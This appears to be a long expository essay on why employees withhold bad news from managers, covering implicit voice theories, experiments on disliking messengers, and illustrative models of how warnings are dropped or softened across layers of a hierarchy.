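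## Implicit voice theories and the habit of self-censorship

Detert and Edmondson (2011) argue in *Implicit Voice Theories* that people often stay silent without weighing the costs and benefits of raising a particular issue with a particular manager. They apply a rule they learned long ago, such as "never bring your boss a problem without a solution", and don't ask whether it fits the situation. Detert and Edmondson call these rules implicit voice theories, meaning taken-for-granted beliefs about when and why it is unsafe or inappropriate to speak up at work. These beliefs concern bosses in general, whereas psychological safety concerns one particular team.

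"Implicit" here means that the engineer doesn't notice she is following her rule at the moment when she could have spoken, even though she can state it and perhaps defend it if asked. She may not even feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, a trade-press article, quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" instead of intense fear.

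A rule and a calculation give different results when circumstances change. In the earlier example, the engineer kept quiet because her expected loss of 7 was greater than her expected benefit of 5. Suppose she moves to a manager with whom the risk of a bad reputation is 5 percent instead of 20. Her expected loss falls to 2.5, so she would speak if she recalculated. But if she keeps following her old rule, she stays silent and therefore never learns that the risk has fallen.

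### The five beliefs

Detert and Edmondson identified five of these beliefs. One is that a boss who created a project or routine will take offense if others criticize it or want to change it. For example, an analyst notices that the weekly forecast always runs high but says nothing because her director built the spreadsheet. He may have built it in an afternoon and not care about it, but she assumes he will be offended.

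Another is the belief that people need solid data or a solution before speaking up. A nurse who has seen three odd readings from a new pump waits until she has a month of them. The engineer with the failing test who holds this belief delays reporting the failure because its cause is still unknown. Of the five beliefs, this one is probably the most damaging to early warnings, including warnings about AI safety, because the first person to notice a problem rarely has proof.

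Employees may also believe that they must not go over the boss's head. For example, a manager tells a vice president in a review that testing is on schedule. An engineer in the room knows about a fault that makes this untrue, but says nothing because contradicting the manager in front of the manager's boss would look disloyal. The vice president hears only the manager's version.

People who believe they must not embarrass the boss in public may hold back even when nobody senior is present. For example, a developer who sees a wrong cost figure on her manager's slide may decide to tell him privately afterwards. The delay does no harm if he corrects the figure that afternoon, but the correction comes too late if the people in the meeting have already approved the budget.

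Finally, people believe that speaking up harms their careers. An accountant who finds duplicate payments leaves them out of his annual review because he thinks people who point out inefficiencies get worse evaluations.

Some of these beliefs, such as "my boss will be offended" and "my evaluation will suffer", are predictions and can be wrong. "Tell the boss in private first" is closer to good manners, and someone who follows it may be very candid in private. Because Detert and Edmondson combine all five beliefs into one score, a high score could reflect either fear or tact. They combine them on the grounds that each assumes it is risky or improper to speak up to people in authority.

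This worry has some statistical support. Knoll, Neves and colleagues used a shortened version of the questionnaire in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. When they compared members of the same team, only the beliefs about offense, career damage and going over the boss's head clearly belonged together. The beliefs about solid data and public embarrassment did not fit well with the rest.

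### The four studies

Detert and Edmondson began with interviews in a large corporation, 190 of them according to Larsen's *In the Presence of Power*, a digest of the research for business owners. The interviews suggested that people were reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company because they held specific beliefs about authority. Ordinary fear explains this reluctance less easily than it explains silence about misconduct, since a suggestion accuses nobody. However, interviews can show only that people state such beliefs, not that the beliefs stop them from speaking.

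A single corporation might also have an unusual culture, so the second study used a survey to test whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. Detert and Edmondson concluded from the research as a whole that these beliefs are widespread.

In the third and fourth studies, Detert and Edmondson turned the five beliefs into a questionnaire of 20 statements, four for each belief. They checked that it measured something distinct from related concepts (discriminant validity) and tested whether it helped predict silence after accounting for established predictors such as personality, attitudes and the work environment (incremental validity). It did, so two employees with similar temperaments and bosses may still differ in how much they withhold, depending on their beliefs about bosses in general.

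The study by Knoll and colleagues gives an idea of how much the beliefs add. They surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 Portuguese organizations, in industries including hospitality, finance and health. Employees rated how open their own manager was, how freely people in the organization could express their views, and how far they agreed with ten of the 20 statements. They also said whether they had stayed silent about problems in the past six weeks out of fear or out of resignation. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in each kind of silence the statistical models explained.

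| Reason for silence | Manager openness and organizational climate | The same, plus implicit voice theories |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation ("nothing will change") | 25% | 34% |
| Fear of negative consequences | 12% | 27% |

Both columns include controls for gender, length of service, and team and organization size. Adding the beliefs more than doubled the explained variation in fearful silence but made less difference for resigned silence. This makes sense because none of the five beliefs is that speaking up is useless. The figures probably overstate the support for the theory because the same people reported their beliefs and their silence in the same survey.

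### Where the beliefs come from and how they spread

Detert and Edmondson suggest that people learn these rules from parents, teachers and coaches, long before they have a manager. A child who has to raise her hand before speaking, or who gets benched for arguing with a coach, may come to expect the same from a boss.

Direct evidence for this idea is scarce, though it is plausible. In *How childhood social class shapes prohibitive voice*, Harutyunyan tested one version of it, that people from lower-class backgrounds learn to see speaking up as less safe and so do it less at work. A survey, an experiment with written scenarios and two behavioral studies did not support the main predictions, although exploratory analyses found effects of people's current social class. Childhood could still matter if children of every class learn much the same deference, but then it would not explain why some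 adults speak up more than others.

Knoll and colleagues accept that the beliefs have early roots but argue that work keeps reshaping them. Suppose a team member challenges the manager in a meeting and he snaps at her. The team talks it over at lunch and agrees to be more careful. The next few times they hold back, the meetings go smoothly, which seems to confirm that they were right. Eventually they stop discussing it. When the chief executive visits, nobody suggests asking a hard question, and a newcomer picks up the habit without hearing about the argument that started it.

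If this happens often, members of the same team should hold similar beliefs, and in the Portuguese data they did to a degree. Differences between teams accounted for 23 percent of the variation in beliefs. Differences between organizations accounted for 20 percent in a separate calculation, but the two figures overlap because the sample had only about two teams per organization. Most of the variation was between members of the same team.

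Teams with more open managers held the self-protective beliefs less strongly. For each extra point of openness on a seven-point scale, agreement with the beliefs was 0.21 points lower. The organization's general climate had no detectable effect once the model included the manager's openness. Knoll and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn more from their immediate team than from the wider organization, but the comparison was not quite fair, because they judged each organization's climate from only about 11 respondents. Openness and climate together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in beliefs. If a manager's openness does change these beliefs, it seems to do so slowly or only a little.

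The survey also measured beliefs only once, so it can't show that anyone's beliefs changed. People who like to speak up may leave managers who aren't open to input, and managers may hire people who share their ideas about deference. Knoll and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and knew of no study that had followed these beliefs over time. Detert and Edmondson had found only a small delayed effect of remembered leader behavior on employees' beliefs.

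Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, found that across four organizations, members of the same team were no more alike in their beliefs than people on different teams. The beliefs did help explain withholding beyond personality and context. In a separate experiment, prompting people to feel anger or fear left their beliefs generally unchanged. The Portuguese employees had spent almost five years in their teams on average, which may have given their beliefs time to converge. Until someone follows new teams from the start, it seems safest to treat the beliefs as mostly personal, with a smaller shared part.

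Silence that comes from a sense of futility may also become a habit. Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues (2024), in *Voice in the Void*, compare resigned silence to learned helplessness, in which someone who has repeatedly failed to influence a situation stops trying, even if trying would now work. An employee who has learned to stay silent this way would in effect be following a sixth rule, that nobody acts on what people like her say.

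### Whether a leader can disprove the beliefs

In *How Leaders Inspire Voice*, Brykman and Maerz (2023) ran an experiment to test whether a new boss can overcome these beliefs if employees already hold them. According to Smith School of Business' *How Leaders Can Help Teams Find Their Voice*, 154 participants completed a survey about their beliefs before coming to the laboratory, where they worked in 42 teams. Each team had three seven-minute sessions to develop new product ideas. The team leader secretly worked for the researchers, who had trained some leaders to accept the team's ideas and others to reject them.

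Teams whose leader accepted ideas came to see the group as a place where people could speak up, and were then more willing to do so in future. The link between this climate and willingness to speak up was strongest in teams whose members had arrived believing that it was risky. Brykman and Maerz reason that people notice a welcoming climate more when they expected the opposite.

Brykman told the Smith School that the study was among the first to show that leaders "can debunk your team members' implicit fears". The data support a narrower claim, because Brykman and Maerz measured the beliefs only before the experiment, and they write that they would not expect short-lived teams to change them permanently. A participant may have decided that this leader was safe while still believing that bosses in general are not. The estimated interaction between climate and beliefs was also imprecise (1.58,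 95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 3.05), so the true effect could be close to zero.

The teams had no later meetings, so the experiment could measure only what participants intended to do in them. The task also involved no bad news. Participants proposed new products to a leader who had invested nothing in those products and had no control over the participants' careers. An engineer whose manager welcomes ideas for a new product may reasonably doubt that he will be as pleased to hear that the current one is failing.

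### Cause or excuse

People who keep quiet for other reasons, such as shyness or lack of interest, may adopt these beliefs afterwards because "you can't raise things without data" sounds better than the real reason. The beliefs would then correlate with silence on a questionnaire even if they didn't cause it.

One way to test this is to ask someone else how much the employee speaks up. Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, collected data from 1,032 employees of an investment firm, 336 of them supervisors. When employees reported how much they spoke up to their leaders, the overall belief score predicted their answers, as did four of the five individual beliefs. When supervisors reported it instead, the only individual belief that predicted speaking up was the one about embarrassing the boss in public, which had not predicted the employees'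 own reports.

This should lower our confidence in the questionnaire results considerably. If the beliefs strongly affected behavior, supervisors should notice at least some of the difference. But the theory is mainly about what people withhold. Supervisors can report only what they hear, and Sherf and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that this is a poor guide to what people withhold.

A better test would resemble O'Reilly's experiments, in which the researchers knew what each sender could have passed on. Researchers could measure people's beliefs, then some weeks later give them a real problem to discover and see who reports it. If the beliefs are only excuses, people who already held them should report the problem about as often as everyone else.

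It would be harder to show that the beliefs work automatically, as the theory claims, because a questionnaire makes people think about beliefs that supposedly operate without thought. Knoll and colleagues suggest measuring reaction times, at least for situations such as meetings, where people have to respond at once. Someone writing a report has hours to think, so the beliefs would have to bias her reasoning instead of replacing it.

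Employees' own accounts of their silence are also hard to interpret. In the Portuguese survey, average agreement with the beliefs was about 4.2 out of 7, but agreement with statements about having stayed silent was only about 2.5. Many people may hold the beliefs without often acting on them, or they may follow them so automatically that they never consider speaking and so have no silence to remember.

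People also probably don't rely on rules alone. Manager openness was still strongly linked to both kinds of silence after Knoll and colleagues controlled for the beliefs, which suggests that employees pay attention to their actual boss. A general belief may work mostly as a starting estimate of the risk, which people then adjust, often by too little.

### When the rules are right

Larsen describes the beliefs as unexamined and says people should "apply some common sense" to them. But an employee who examines them may find that they are correct. NC State's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) covers a field study and a scenario experiment on how leaders respond to different kinds of voice. The researchers argued that leaders find challenges from followers more threatening than supportive comments, which they take as a sign of shared goals, and that they give challengers less autonomy and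 responsibility in return. The results mostly supported these predictions. The researchers also expected a challenge to seem less threatening from someone who often helped the leader.

The belief that bosses take criticism personally therefore has some basis. So does the belief about careers, since less responsibility now probably means fewer chances of promotion later. But the rules are too general, because they don't distinguish between a boss who resents every objection and one who welcomes them, or between a new employee and a colleague who has earned the boss's trust.

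*The impact of supervisor–employee self-protective implicit voice* reports that employees who held self-protective beliefs about speaking up more strongly had worse working relationships with their supervisors. The beliefs may damage the relationship, because a supervisor finds it hard to trust someone who never volunteers anything. Alternatively, employees with difficult supervisors may have correctly learned to be careful.

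Even an inaccurate rule about when to speak up can make sense for the person who follows it. If an engineer stays silent under a manager who would have thanked her, she loses a little credit, but the company may lose a product. If she speaks up to a manager who punishes her, most of the harm falls on her. Someone who can't tell how her manager will react may prefer to keep quiet, so an organization could miss most of its warnings even when its employees are acting sensibly.

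### Why an open manager may still hear little

A manager who sincerely wants bad news can therefore hear very little of it. Some of his staff are still reacting to a previous boss, or to a teacher, and he may attribute their silence to a lack of initiative.

A manager's openness also seems to reduce silence from futility more than silence from fear. In the Portuguese study, each extra point of manager openness was associated with 0.75 points less resigned silence but only 0.49 points less fearful silence.

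Praising employees who speak up can also backfire. Psych Safety's *Enviable Support*, a summary of a 2026 paper, describes evidence that employees whose ideas a manager visibly favors may go quiet because they worry their colleagues will envy them. This pressure comes from peers, whom the standard questionnaire on implicit voice theories leaves out.

Announcing an open-door policy is unlikely to be enough. Knoll and colleagues argue that such beliefs change only through repeated, consistent and visible actions that contradict them, and they recommend that teams first discuss which rules they follow. It may help to address the rules one by one. A manager can say he wants to hear about failures before anyone knows the cause, and then thank the first person who reports one. He can ask for objections privately before a public review, so that nobody has to choose between embarrassing him and keeping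 quiet.

Employees need time to unlearn the belief that speaking up to a boss is risky, and growing organizations lack that time. If a company triples its staff in a year, at least two-thirds of its employees have been there for less than a year, and most of them learned how to treat a boss somewhere else. Many will also change managers as the company reorganizes, so each manager has only a few months to show them that speaking up is safe.

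## How managers' reactions shape what they are told next

Employees judge whether it is safe to speak up partly by watching what happens to colleagues who do. When an engineer reports a failing test, for example, her teammates notice how their manager reacts and adjust what they tell him next time.

The loop can end in silence even under a manager who usually reacts well. The engineer from the earlier example speaks up if she sees a 10 percent risk of getting a reputation for complaining but keeps quiet at 20 percent. Suppose her manager snaps at one in ten people who bring him bad news, and his staff judge him by the last five reports they saw. The first time he snaps, they put the risk at one in five and stop reporting. The chance that he snaps at least once in ten reports is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. With no more reports to react to, he can't show his staff that they have misjudged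 him. Someone who bases her estimate on eight or more reports could see one bad reaction and keep talking, but people who joined the team last month haven't seen that many.

The Everyday Psych blog post *The Bearer of Bad News* retells an extreme case from Plutarch. Tigranes, the king of Armenia, beheaded the first messenger who told him that a Roman army was coming. Nobody dared to bring him further information, so he fought the war without it.

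### Disliking a blameless messenger

Milder reactions are much more common, and they occur even when the messenger has done nothing wrong. John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, report eleven experiments on how people see someone who merely passes on bad news. Warren (2019), in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality*, describes several of them. In the first, participants could win an extra $2 depending on whether a research assistant drew an odd or an even number from a hat. The assistant handed the number to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost rated this colleague less likeable than winners did.

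As in the experiment with the two nurses, people dislike the person who delivers the news, not bystanders. John and colleagues also distinguish this dislike from the irritation people feel when they hear something they disagree with. They argue that bad news makes people look for a reason it happened, and that the messenger is the nearest person they can attribute one to. In another experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought the assistant who told them so had been hoping they would lose.

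People dislike the messenger more when the news is unexpected or makes little sense. Study participants who imagined an airline employee announcing a three-hour delay liked the employee less if another plane had taken their flight's departure slot than if flights were still leaving in the scheduled order. If this carries over to work, the first person to report a fault will get a worse reaction than the people who confirm it later. Waiting probably won't help, because a fault kept quiet for a month will be an even bigger surprise.

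According to Everyday Psych, messengers who apologized or expressed empathy still got poor ratings. Ratings improved when the messenger clearly wanted the same result as the participant, for example because both would win money on the same number. An engineer might therefore do better to explain that she wants the launch to succeed than to apologize. This is harder to do convincingly at work, though, where a manager may suspect that she just wants more time.

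These experiments show that people can dislike a messenger even when they have no defensible reason to blame her. But like the experiments on the mum effect, they leave out lasting relationships and power. A manager who has worked with an engineer for two years can judge her character on better evidence than one unwelcome report. However, Warren notes that one of the experiments also found lower ratings of the messenger's competence, which is much closer than likability to what a manager records in a performance review.

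### Managers who doubt their own ability

Some managers avoid bad news by not asking for it. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, studied managers with low "managerial self-efficacy", who doubt they can meet the demands of the role. In a field study, these managers asked for input less often than more confident managers did, and their employees spoke up less.

The field study alone could not show whether managers' self-doubt led to their staff's silence or resulted from it, since a manager might come to doubt himself because his staff never tell him anything. Fast and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that made some participants feel less capable as managers. Those participants asked for less input, thought worse of an employee who spoke up and were less willing to act on the suggestion. The results pointed to defensiveness as the reason. Someone who already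 feels inadequate hears a suggested improvement as further evidence of inadequacy.

An insecure manager who hears less will probably make worse decisions, which may make him doubt himself more, though that last step is conjecture. His staff cannot easily distinguish him from a manager who is too arrogant to ask. Reassuring him might improve upward reporting more than telling him to be humble. Companies that promote many people into their first management job should expect some of them to be insecure.

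### What an open manager changes

*Leadership behavior and employee voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) compared two styles of leadership that might encourage employees of a restaurant chain to speak up. An open manager listens to ideas and considers them fairly. A "transformational" leader inspires people with a vision and urges them to do more than they thought they could.

Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* summarizes the two studies. In the first, 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts described their general manager and reported how much they spoke up. Both leadership styles were associated with speaking up more, but the same people had reported on both. The second study followed 223 shift managers over ten months and controlled for how much they already spoke up. Only openness still predicted how much they spoke up later, apparently because it made them feel safe.

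The effects were modest. Leadership explained an additional 6 percent of the variation in voice in the first study and 2 percent in the second. Without the adjustment for earlier voice, the figure for the second study was 8 percent. That adjustment is strict, because a general manager's openness had probably influenced his shift managers before the study began. Detert and Burris suggest that openness may matter more in other jobs, since restaurant workers who dislike their boss can take their skills to "the store down the street".

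Openness was also more strongly linked to voice among shift managers whose bosses rated them as better performers. That could mean fewer early warnings, because an engineer whose part keeps failing may well have a poor rating. One of the paper's graphs shows predicted voice falling among weaker performers as transformational leadership rises. The paper doesn't discuss that decline, and it may be an accident of the statistical model. But it could also be real, because if a leader has persuaded everyone that the product will change the world, a struggling employee who says it doesn't work may sound uncommitted.

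While the restaurant studies measured how much people spoke, *Can we talk?* (Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues, 2021) looked at how much they withheld. It surveyed employees of a large healthcare organization over three weeks about the hierarchical mum effect. Employees who had a good relationship with their manager felt more empowered, and empowered employees withheld less. The link was stronger where people were less preoccupied with the bottom line.

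Spreading the survey over three weeks makes it less likely that a passing mood affected all the answers. But the survey does not show that a better relationship causes candor, since hiding problems may itself damage the relationship. Morrison reports evidence of an inverted U, in which people speak up less when their relationship with the boss is either poor or extremely good. Someone who has become the boss's friend may stay quiet to protect the friendship.

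### Leaders several levels up

An engineer who trusts her manager completely may still keep quiet because of a vice president. For *Speaking up to higher-ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) interviewed 89 people in two manufacturing and two research and development units of a high-tech multinational. When interviewees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they mentioned "skip-level leaders", two to five levels above them, nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

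Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* describes this influence as partly indirect, through the stories employees tell each other and through the policies and office layouts that senior leaders control. But skip-level leaders also meet junior staff in person more often than an organization chart suggests, because they visit to gather information, solve problems or decide who gets money and people.

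If every manager has 8 direct reports, a vice president over 512 engineers has only 8 directors, and only they see the vice president often enough to know whether an angry outburst was typical. The engineers may hear about one meeting and nothing else for a year. In the earlier calculation, staff gave up after one bad reaction in five, and an engineer who knows a single story about the vice president has even less evidence than that.

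The interviewees' reasons for silence also differed by the leader's level. With immediate supervisors, they mentioned futility about 1.8 times as often as fear, usually because they thought the supervisor lacked the power to act. With skip-level leaders, they mentioned fear more often, and when they described speaking up as futile, they thought the leader would not care enough to act. Psych Safety adds that much of this fear was almost automatic deference to rank and had little to do with the leader's behavior. A vice president who behaves exactly like a well-liked supervisor may therefore still frighten people.

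How often people mention a leader does not measure how much that leader affects them, partly because a senior executive's outburst makes a better story than a supervisor's shrug. All the interviews also came from one company. Still, Detert and Treviño identify a problem with adding layers that is separate from garbled messages, because each new layer adds another leader whose reaction employees have to guess. The most influential leaders were those who could resolve a unit's main uncertainties, namely plant directors in manufacturing and divisional leaders in research and development.

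### The manager in the middle

After receiving the engineer's report, her manager has to write his own. When he tells the director about the failing test, he is easier to blame than the assistant who read out a number, because he approved the design, assigned the work and promised the date. The director may reasonably ask why he didn't notice sooner.

The manager's reaction to the engineer therefore depends partly on how he expects the director to react. If the director tends to blame managers for their teams' faults, the engineer's news threatens the manager before he has decided what to do about it. If the director ignores him, he can't get the engineer the help she needs, and she learns that telling him is pointless. This would fit the accounts of interviewees who thought their supervisors lacked the power to act.

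He can protect himself without saying anything false, for example by waiting for confirmation. Suppose four in five failing tests pass when repeated two days later. By waiting, he spares the director four false alarms for every real fault, but reports the real one two days late. The company gains if that delay does less harm than four interruptions of the director's work. But he also avoids four awkward conversations, which matter to him and not to the company, so he will tend to wait even when the delay does more harm than the interruptions would. A useful check is whether he also waits two days before reporting a good result, since Dibble's scorers mostly double-checked low scores.

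He can also try to fix the problem before reporting it. If he succeeds, the director hears either nothing or a success story, which does little harm in a single case. But if three teams each repair the same faulty component without mentioning it, nobody above them can see that the component is bad. If he fails, the director learns of the problem only after the team has used up the time in which others could have helped.

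He can also combine the fault with better news. "Nineteen of twenty tests pass, and we are looking into the last one" is accurate, but it makes the project sound 95 percent successful. If the failed test checks whether the device catches fire, the other nineteen hardly matter. The director could find this out by asking which test failed, but nothing in the sentence suggests a need to ask.

A manager who does any of these things can defend them as prudent, and often he will be right. He may not know which motive he acted on. These incentives explain why a manager might filter bad news, but not how much of it he filters.

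A manager can also strengthen a warning by passing it on. Morrison notes that supervisors give higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees do it more often. A director who would have forgotten a junior engineer's doubts may take them seriously if the engineer's manager repeats them as his own.

### False alarms and the case for filtering

Most of what employees could report is not worth a director's time. A director with 8 managers and 64 engineers would need about 21 hours a month, more than half a working week, to spend 20 minutes on one concern from each engineer. Sorting real problems from false alarms is part of a manager's job, and each manager would need less than three hours a month to do it for their own team.

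Managers also have reasons to doubt what they hear. An engineer who calls a deadline unsafe may be right but may also want a lighter workload. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, acknowledge that some leaders see employees' input as self-interested, old or useless, and that researchers had paid much more attention to what makes people speak up than to whether speaking up helps.

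To see whether speaking up helps, Detert and colleagues collected data from 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units were more effective when more people, from inside or outside the unit, took their concerns to its leader. They were less effective when employees mostly raised concerns with coworkers who had little power to change anything. The second result may partly reflect badly run units giving people more to complain about, although this is somewhat less likely because the researchers measured effectiveness later than they measured speaking up. They also expect people to choose their issues more carefully when they speak to a boss than when they vent to a colleague. If so, employees have already screened the concerns that reach a manager, who should be slower to dismiss them than he would be to dismiss office grumbling.

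A manager can reject a false alarm without discouraging the next one, but this takes some care. If four in five alarms are false, four in five of the reactions staff see are to someone who was wrong. If the manager thanks only the people who turn out to be right, the others will learn that they need proof before speaking up, which is one of the five beliefs that Detert and Edmondson describe. It takes a minute to tell an engineer that the fault was a loose cable and that the manager would want to hear about the next one too.

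This is harder with an employee who complains every week for her own benefit. A manager is being sensible when he starts to discount her reports, but newer colleagues who don't know about her earlier complaints may see him brush her off and conclude that he does this to everyone.

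## How losses add up over several layers

Each manager in a chain may have a defensible reason for leaving something out, but the next manager sees only what remains, so small losses can multiply. Suppose each person passes a warning on to their superior with the same probability, p, regardless of what happened at lower levels. The warning then survives n handoffs with probability p^n. If p is 0.8, the chance is 80 percent after one handoff, 64 percent after two, and 33 percent after five.

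Softening compounds in the same way. If each person lowers the stated severity by 10 percent, a problem the engineer would rate 10 out of 10 reaches her manager as a 9 and the director as an 8.1. After five handoffs it is a 5.9.

| Handoffs | Chance that the warning arrives | Stated severity that remains | Chance of a problem if the top hears nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 3.8% |
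| 3 | 51% | 73% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 41% | 66% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 7.0% |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any company. The last column applies when one project in ten has a serious problem and nobody raises false alarms. If d is the chance that a warning about a serious problem arrives, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a problem when no warning arrives as 0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9].

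If the head of a company has 100 such projects and ten are in trouble, she hears eight warnings after one handoff, and two problems remain among the 92 quiet projects. After five handoffs she hears about three warnings, and nearly seven problems remain among the other 97. A quiet project then has about a 7 percent chance of being in trouble, not much lower than the 10 percent risk across all the projects. If she treats this silence like a direct report's, she underestimates the risk by a factor of about three.

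The earlier formula for layers links delivery to headcount. A report needs L handoffs to pass through L layers, so a company with a span of control of 8 that grows from 512 staff to 4,096 adds one handoff and delivers 41 percent of warnings instead of 51 percent. Tripling headcount adds 0.53 of a layer on average, which cuts delivery by about 11 percent (0.8^0.53 ≈ 0.89). A change in behavior can cut it much more. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.7 in a company that keeps its three layers, delivery drops from 51 percent to 34 percent. On these numbers, whether new managers pass warnings on matters more to a company that triples than how many levels of managers it has.

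### Several routes to the top

A warning may also reach the top by more than one route, for example through a project manager as well as a department head. Three independent five-step routes all fail with probability (1 − 0.33)^3, or 0.30, so the warning arrives 70 percent of the time. That is much better than the 33 percent for one route, but still worse than a single handoff.

Extra routes help less when they share a manager. If all three end with the same vice president, who decides once whether to tell the head, the chance of delivery is 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.8^4)^3], or 64 percent. Adding more routes below her cannot raise it above 80 percent. If the routes share their last two managers, the chance falls to 57 percent.

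Engineers can build reliable machines out of unreliable parts by adding more parts, though Sah (1991) points out in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that perfect reliability would take infinitely many parts, at infinite cost. This approach works less well with people, because they distort information when they communicate and can pass their errors on to one another, which makes their mistakes less independent.

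### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Handoffs are not independent, because whatever makes a warning awkward for one manager often makes it awkward for the next. Suppose that half of all warnings are easy and always get passed on, while each manager passes on only 60 percent of the awkward ones. The first handoff still lets through 80 percent of all warnings. After five handoffs, all of the easy warnings arrive but only 8 percent of the awkward ones do, or 54 percent overall. The simple formula therefore overstates the total loss but understates the loss of awkward warnings. Because the head still hears plenty of bad news, he or she may conclude that the chain works.

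Trimming and dropping can also combine. Suppose an engineer rates a fault 9, each person trims the rating by 10% when reporting it upward, and each manager passes on only what they hear as a 7 or more. The manager hears 8.1 and the director hears 7.3, so both pass it on. The vice president hears 6.6 and drops it, although she would have passed it on if she had heard the engineer's rating.

Real messages lose information unevenly rather than by a steady 10 percent. *Communication and its constraints on the structure of organisations* describes an experiment in which people passed spoken information along a series of listeners. Distortions often gave a message the opposite of its required effect, and there were critical levels of loss. A chain may therefore work tolerably for a few handoffs and then deliver a message that is worse than no message.

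The formula could be too pessimistic about a large problem that many people can see, such as a fire in a laboratory. Several people usually notice a fire, they have different managers, and someone outside the company may call the head directly. Anyone who hides it also runs a high risk of being found out. But if only one team can see a large problem, such as a flaw in the central design of a product, the formula could be too optimistic, because that team has more to lose by reporting it than by reporting a small problem.

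If the head knows that all five people each trimmed a rating by 10 percent, she can divide the 5.9 she receives by 0.59 and recover the original 10. This is harder if some managers trim nothing and others trim 20 percent, because a rating of 3.3 could then be a 10 that all five trimmed by 20 percent or a 3.3 that nobody changed. If a warning never reaches her, she has no number to correct and can only treat silence as weaker evidence that all is well.

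### Tullock, Downs and Williamson

In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), the economist Gordon Tullock compared a hierarchy to the game of "whispering down the lane", in which, according to Econlib, error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain. In the simple model above, however, the surviving share shrinks exponentially, so the share lost grows more slowly with each layer, from 20 percent to 36, 49, 59 and 67.

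Tullock also argued that reports can be distorted even when nobody garbles them, because officials advance by pleasing their superiors. This would make their errors mostly lean in the same direction, unlike the errors in a children's whispering game. Mises Wire gives the example of a president who receives a two-page memo distilled from the work of hundreds of thousands of intelligence agents. In theory, this makes the president the best-informed person in the country, but only if each official along the way has a reason to pass the truth upward.

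In *Inside Bureaucracy*, Downs (1967) developed a theory of how officials make decisions, including how they handle information. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites his observation that officials can effectively receive messages from fewer people when the messages are longer. Officials therefore condense what they pass on. If six officials in turn each cut a report in half, 64 pages become one, and whether that harms anyone depends on what they leave out.

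Downs also studied the losses that occur as orders move down a chain of command, which he called "authority leakage" in a 1966 paper for the RAND Corporation. A writer for Econlib has since proposed "information leakage" for the corresponding loss on the way up.

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) uses the downward loss to explain why firms do not grow forever. Suppose subordinates carry out only a fraction α of what their superior intends. A firm with L layers and a span of s has s^L workers but gets the useful output of only (αs)^L. With a span of 8 and an α of 0.9, each new layer multiplies the workforce by 8 and useful output by 7.2. Useful output per worker falls by a tenth with each layer, until adding another costs more than it brings in.

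We cannot simply reuse Williamson's α for warnings. A boss who gives an order knows that she gave it and can check whether anyone obeyed, but she does not know to ask about a warning she never received. Even for orders, the effect of layers on a firm's size depends on how supervision works. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, showed that the number of layers does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them, but may limit it if they can. Something similar could hold for reports, since a manager who never knows which project the head will look into next takes a greater risk by leaving something out.

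Williamson's model also keeps α constant over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, simulated hierarchies in which the quality of vertical communication changes over time. They conjecture that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable and cannot recover. The simulation makes this plausible under its assumptions, but it is not evidence that real companies follow the same path.

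### Layers that remove false alarms

All of this treats a dropped message as a loss, but most managers also drop messages that aren't worth passing on. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways for fallible managers to choose projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if the lower manager and then the higher one approve it. In a "polyarchy", either manager can approve a project alone, so a project that one rejects can still go ahead if the other approves it. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

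The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose 100 reports come in, 10 real and 90 false alarms, and each manager passes on 80 percent of the real ones and 20 percent of the false alarms.

| Managers who screen the reports | Real warnings left | False alarms left | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 88% |
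| 5 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 99% |

After five screens, the head can trust nearly everything she hears, but two-thirds of the real problems never reach her. The best number of screens depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The second manager removes 14.4 false alarms and loses 1.6 real warnings, so adding him helps only if missing a real problem is less than nine times as bad as chasing a false one. For the third manager, the limit is about twice as bad. If the fault could start a fire, a miss might be hundreds of times worse than a false alarm, and then even the first screen does more harm than good unless the head has no time to read 100 reports. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) calculated the best size for each kind of organization in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, accounting for both kinds of error and the cost of evaluating more projects.

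The loss comes largely from how the managers are arranged, not from the managers themselves. Suppose the same five work as a committee, where all of them read every report and send it to the head if at least three think it is real. If they judge independently, 94 percent of real warnings get through and only 6 percent of false alarms. The chain delivers 33 percent of real warnings because any one manager can block a report. The committee takes far more of their time, though, since all five must read all 100 reports, while the last manager in the chain sees only about four.

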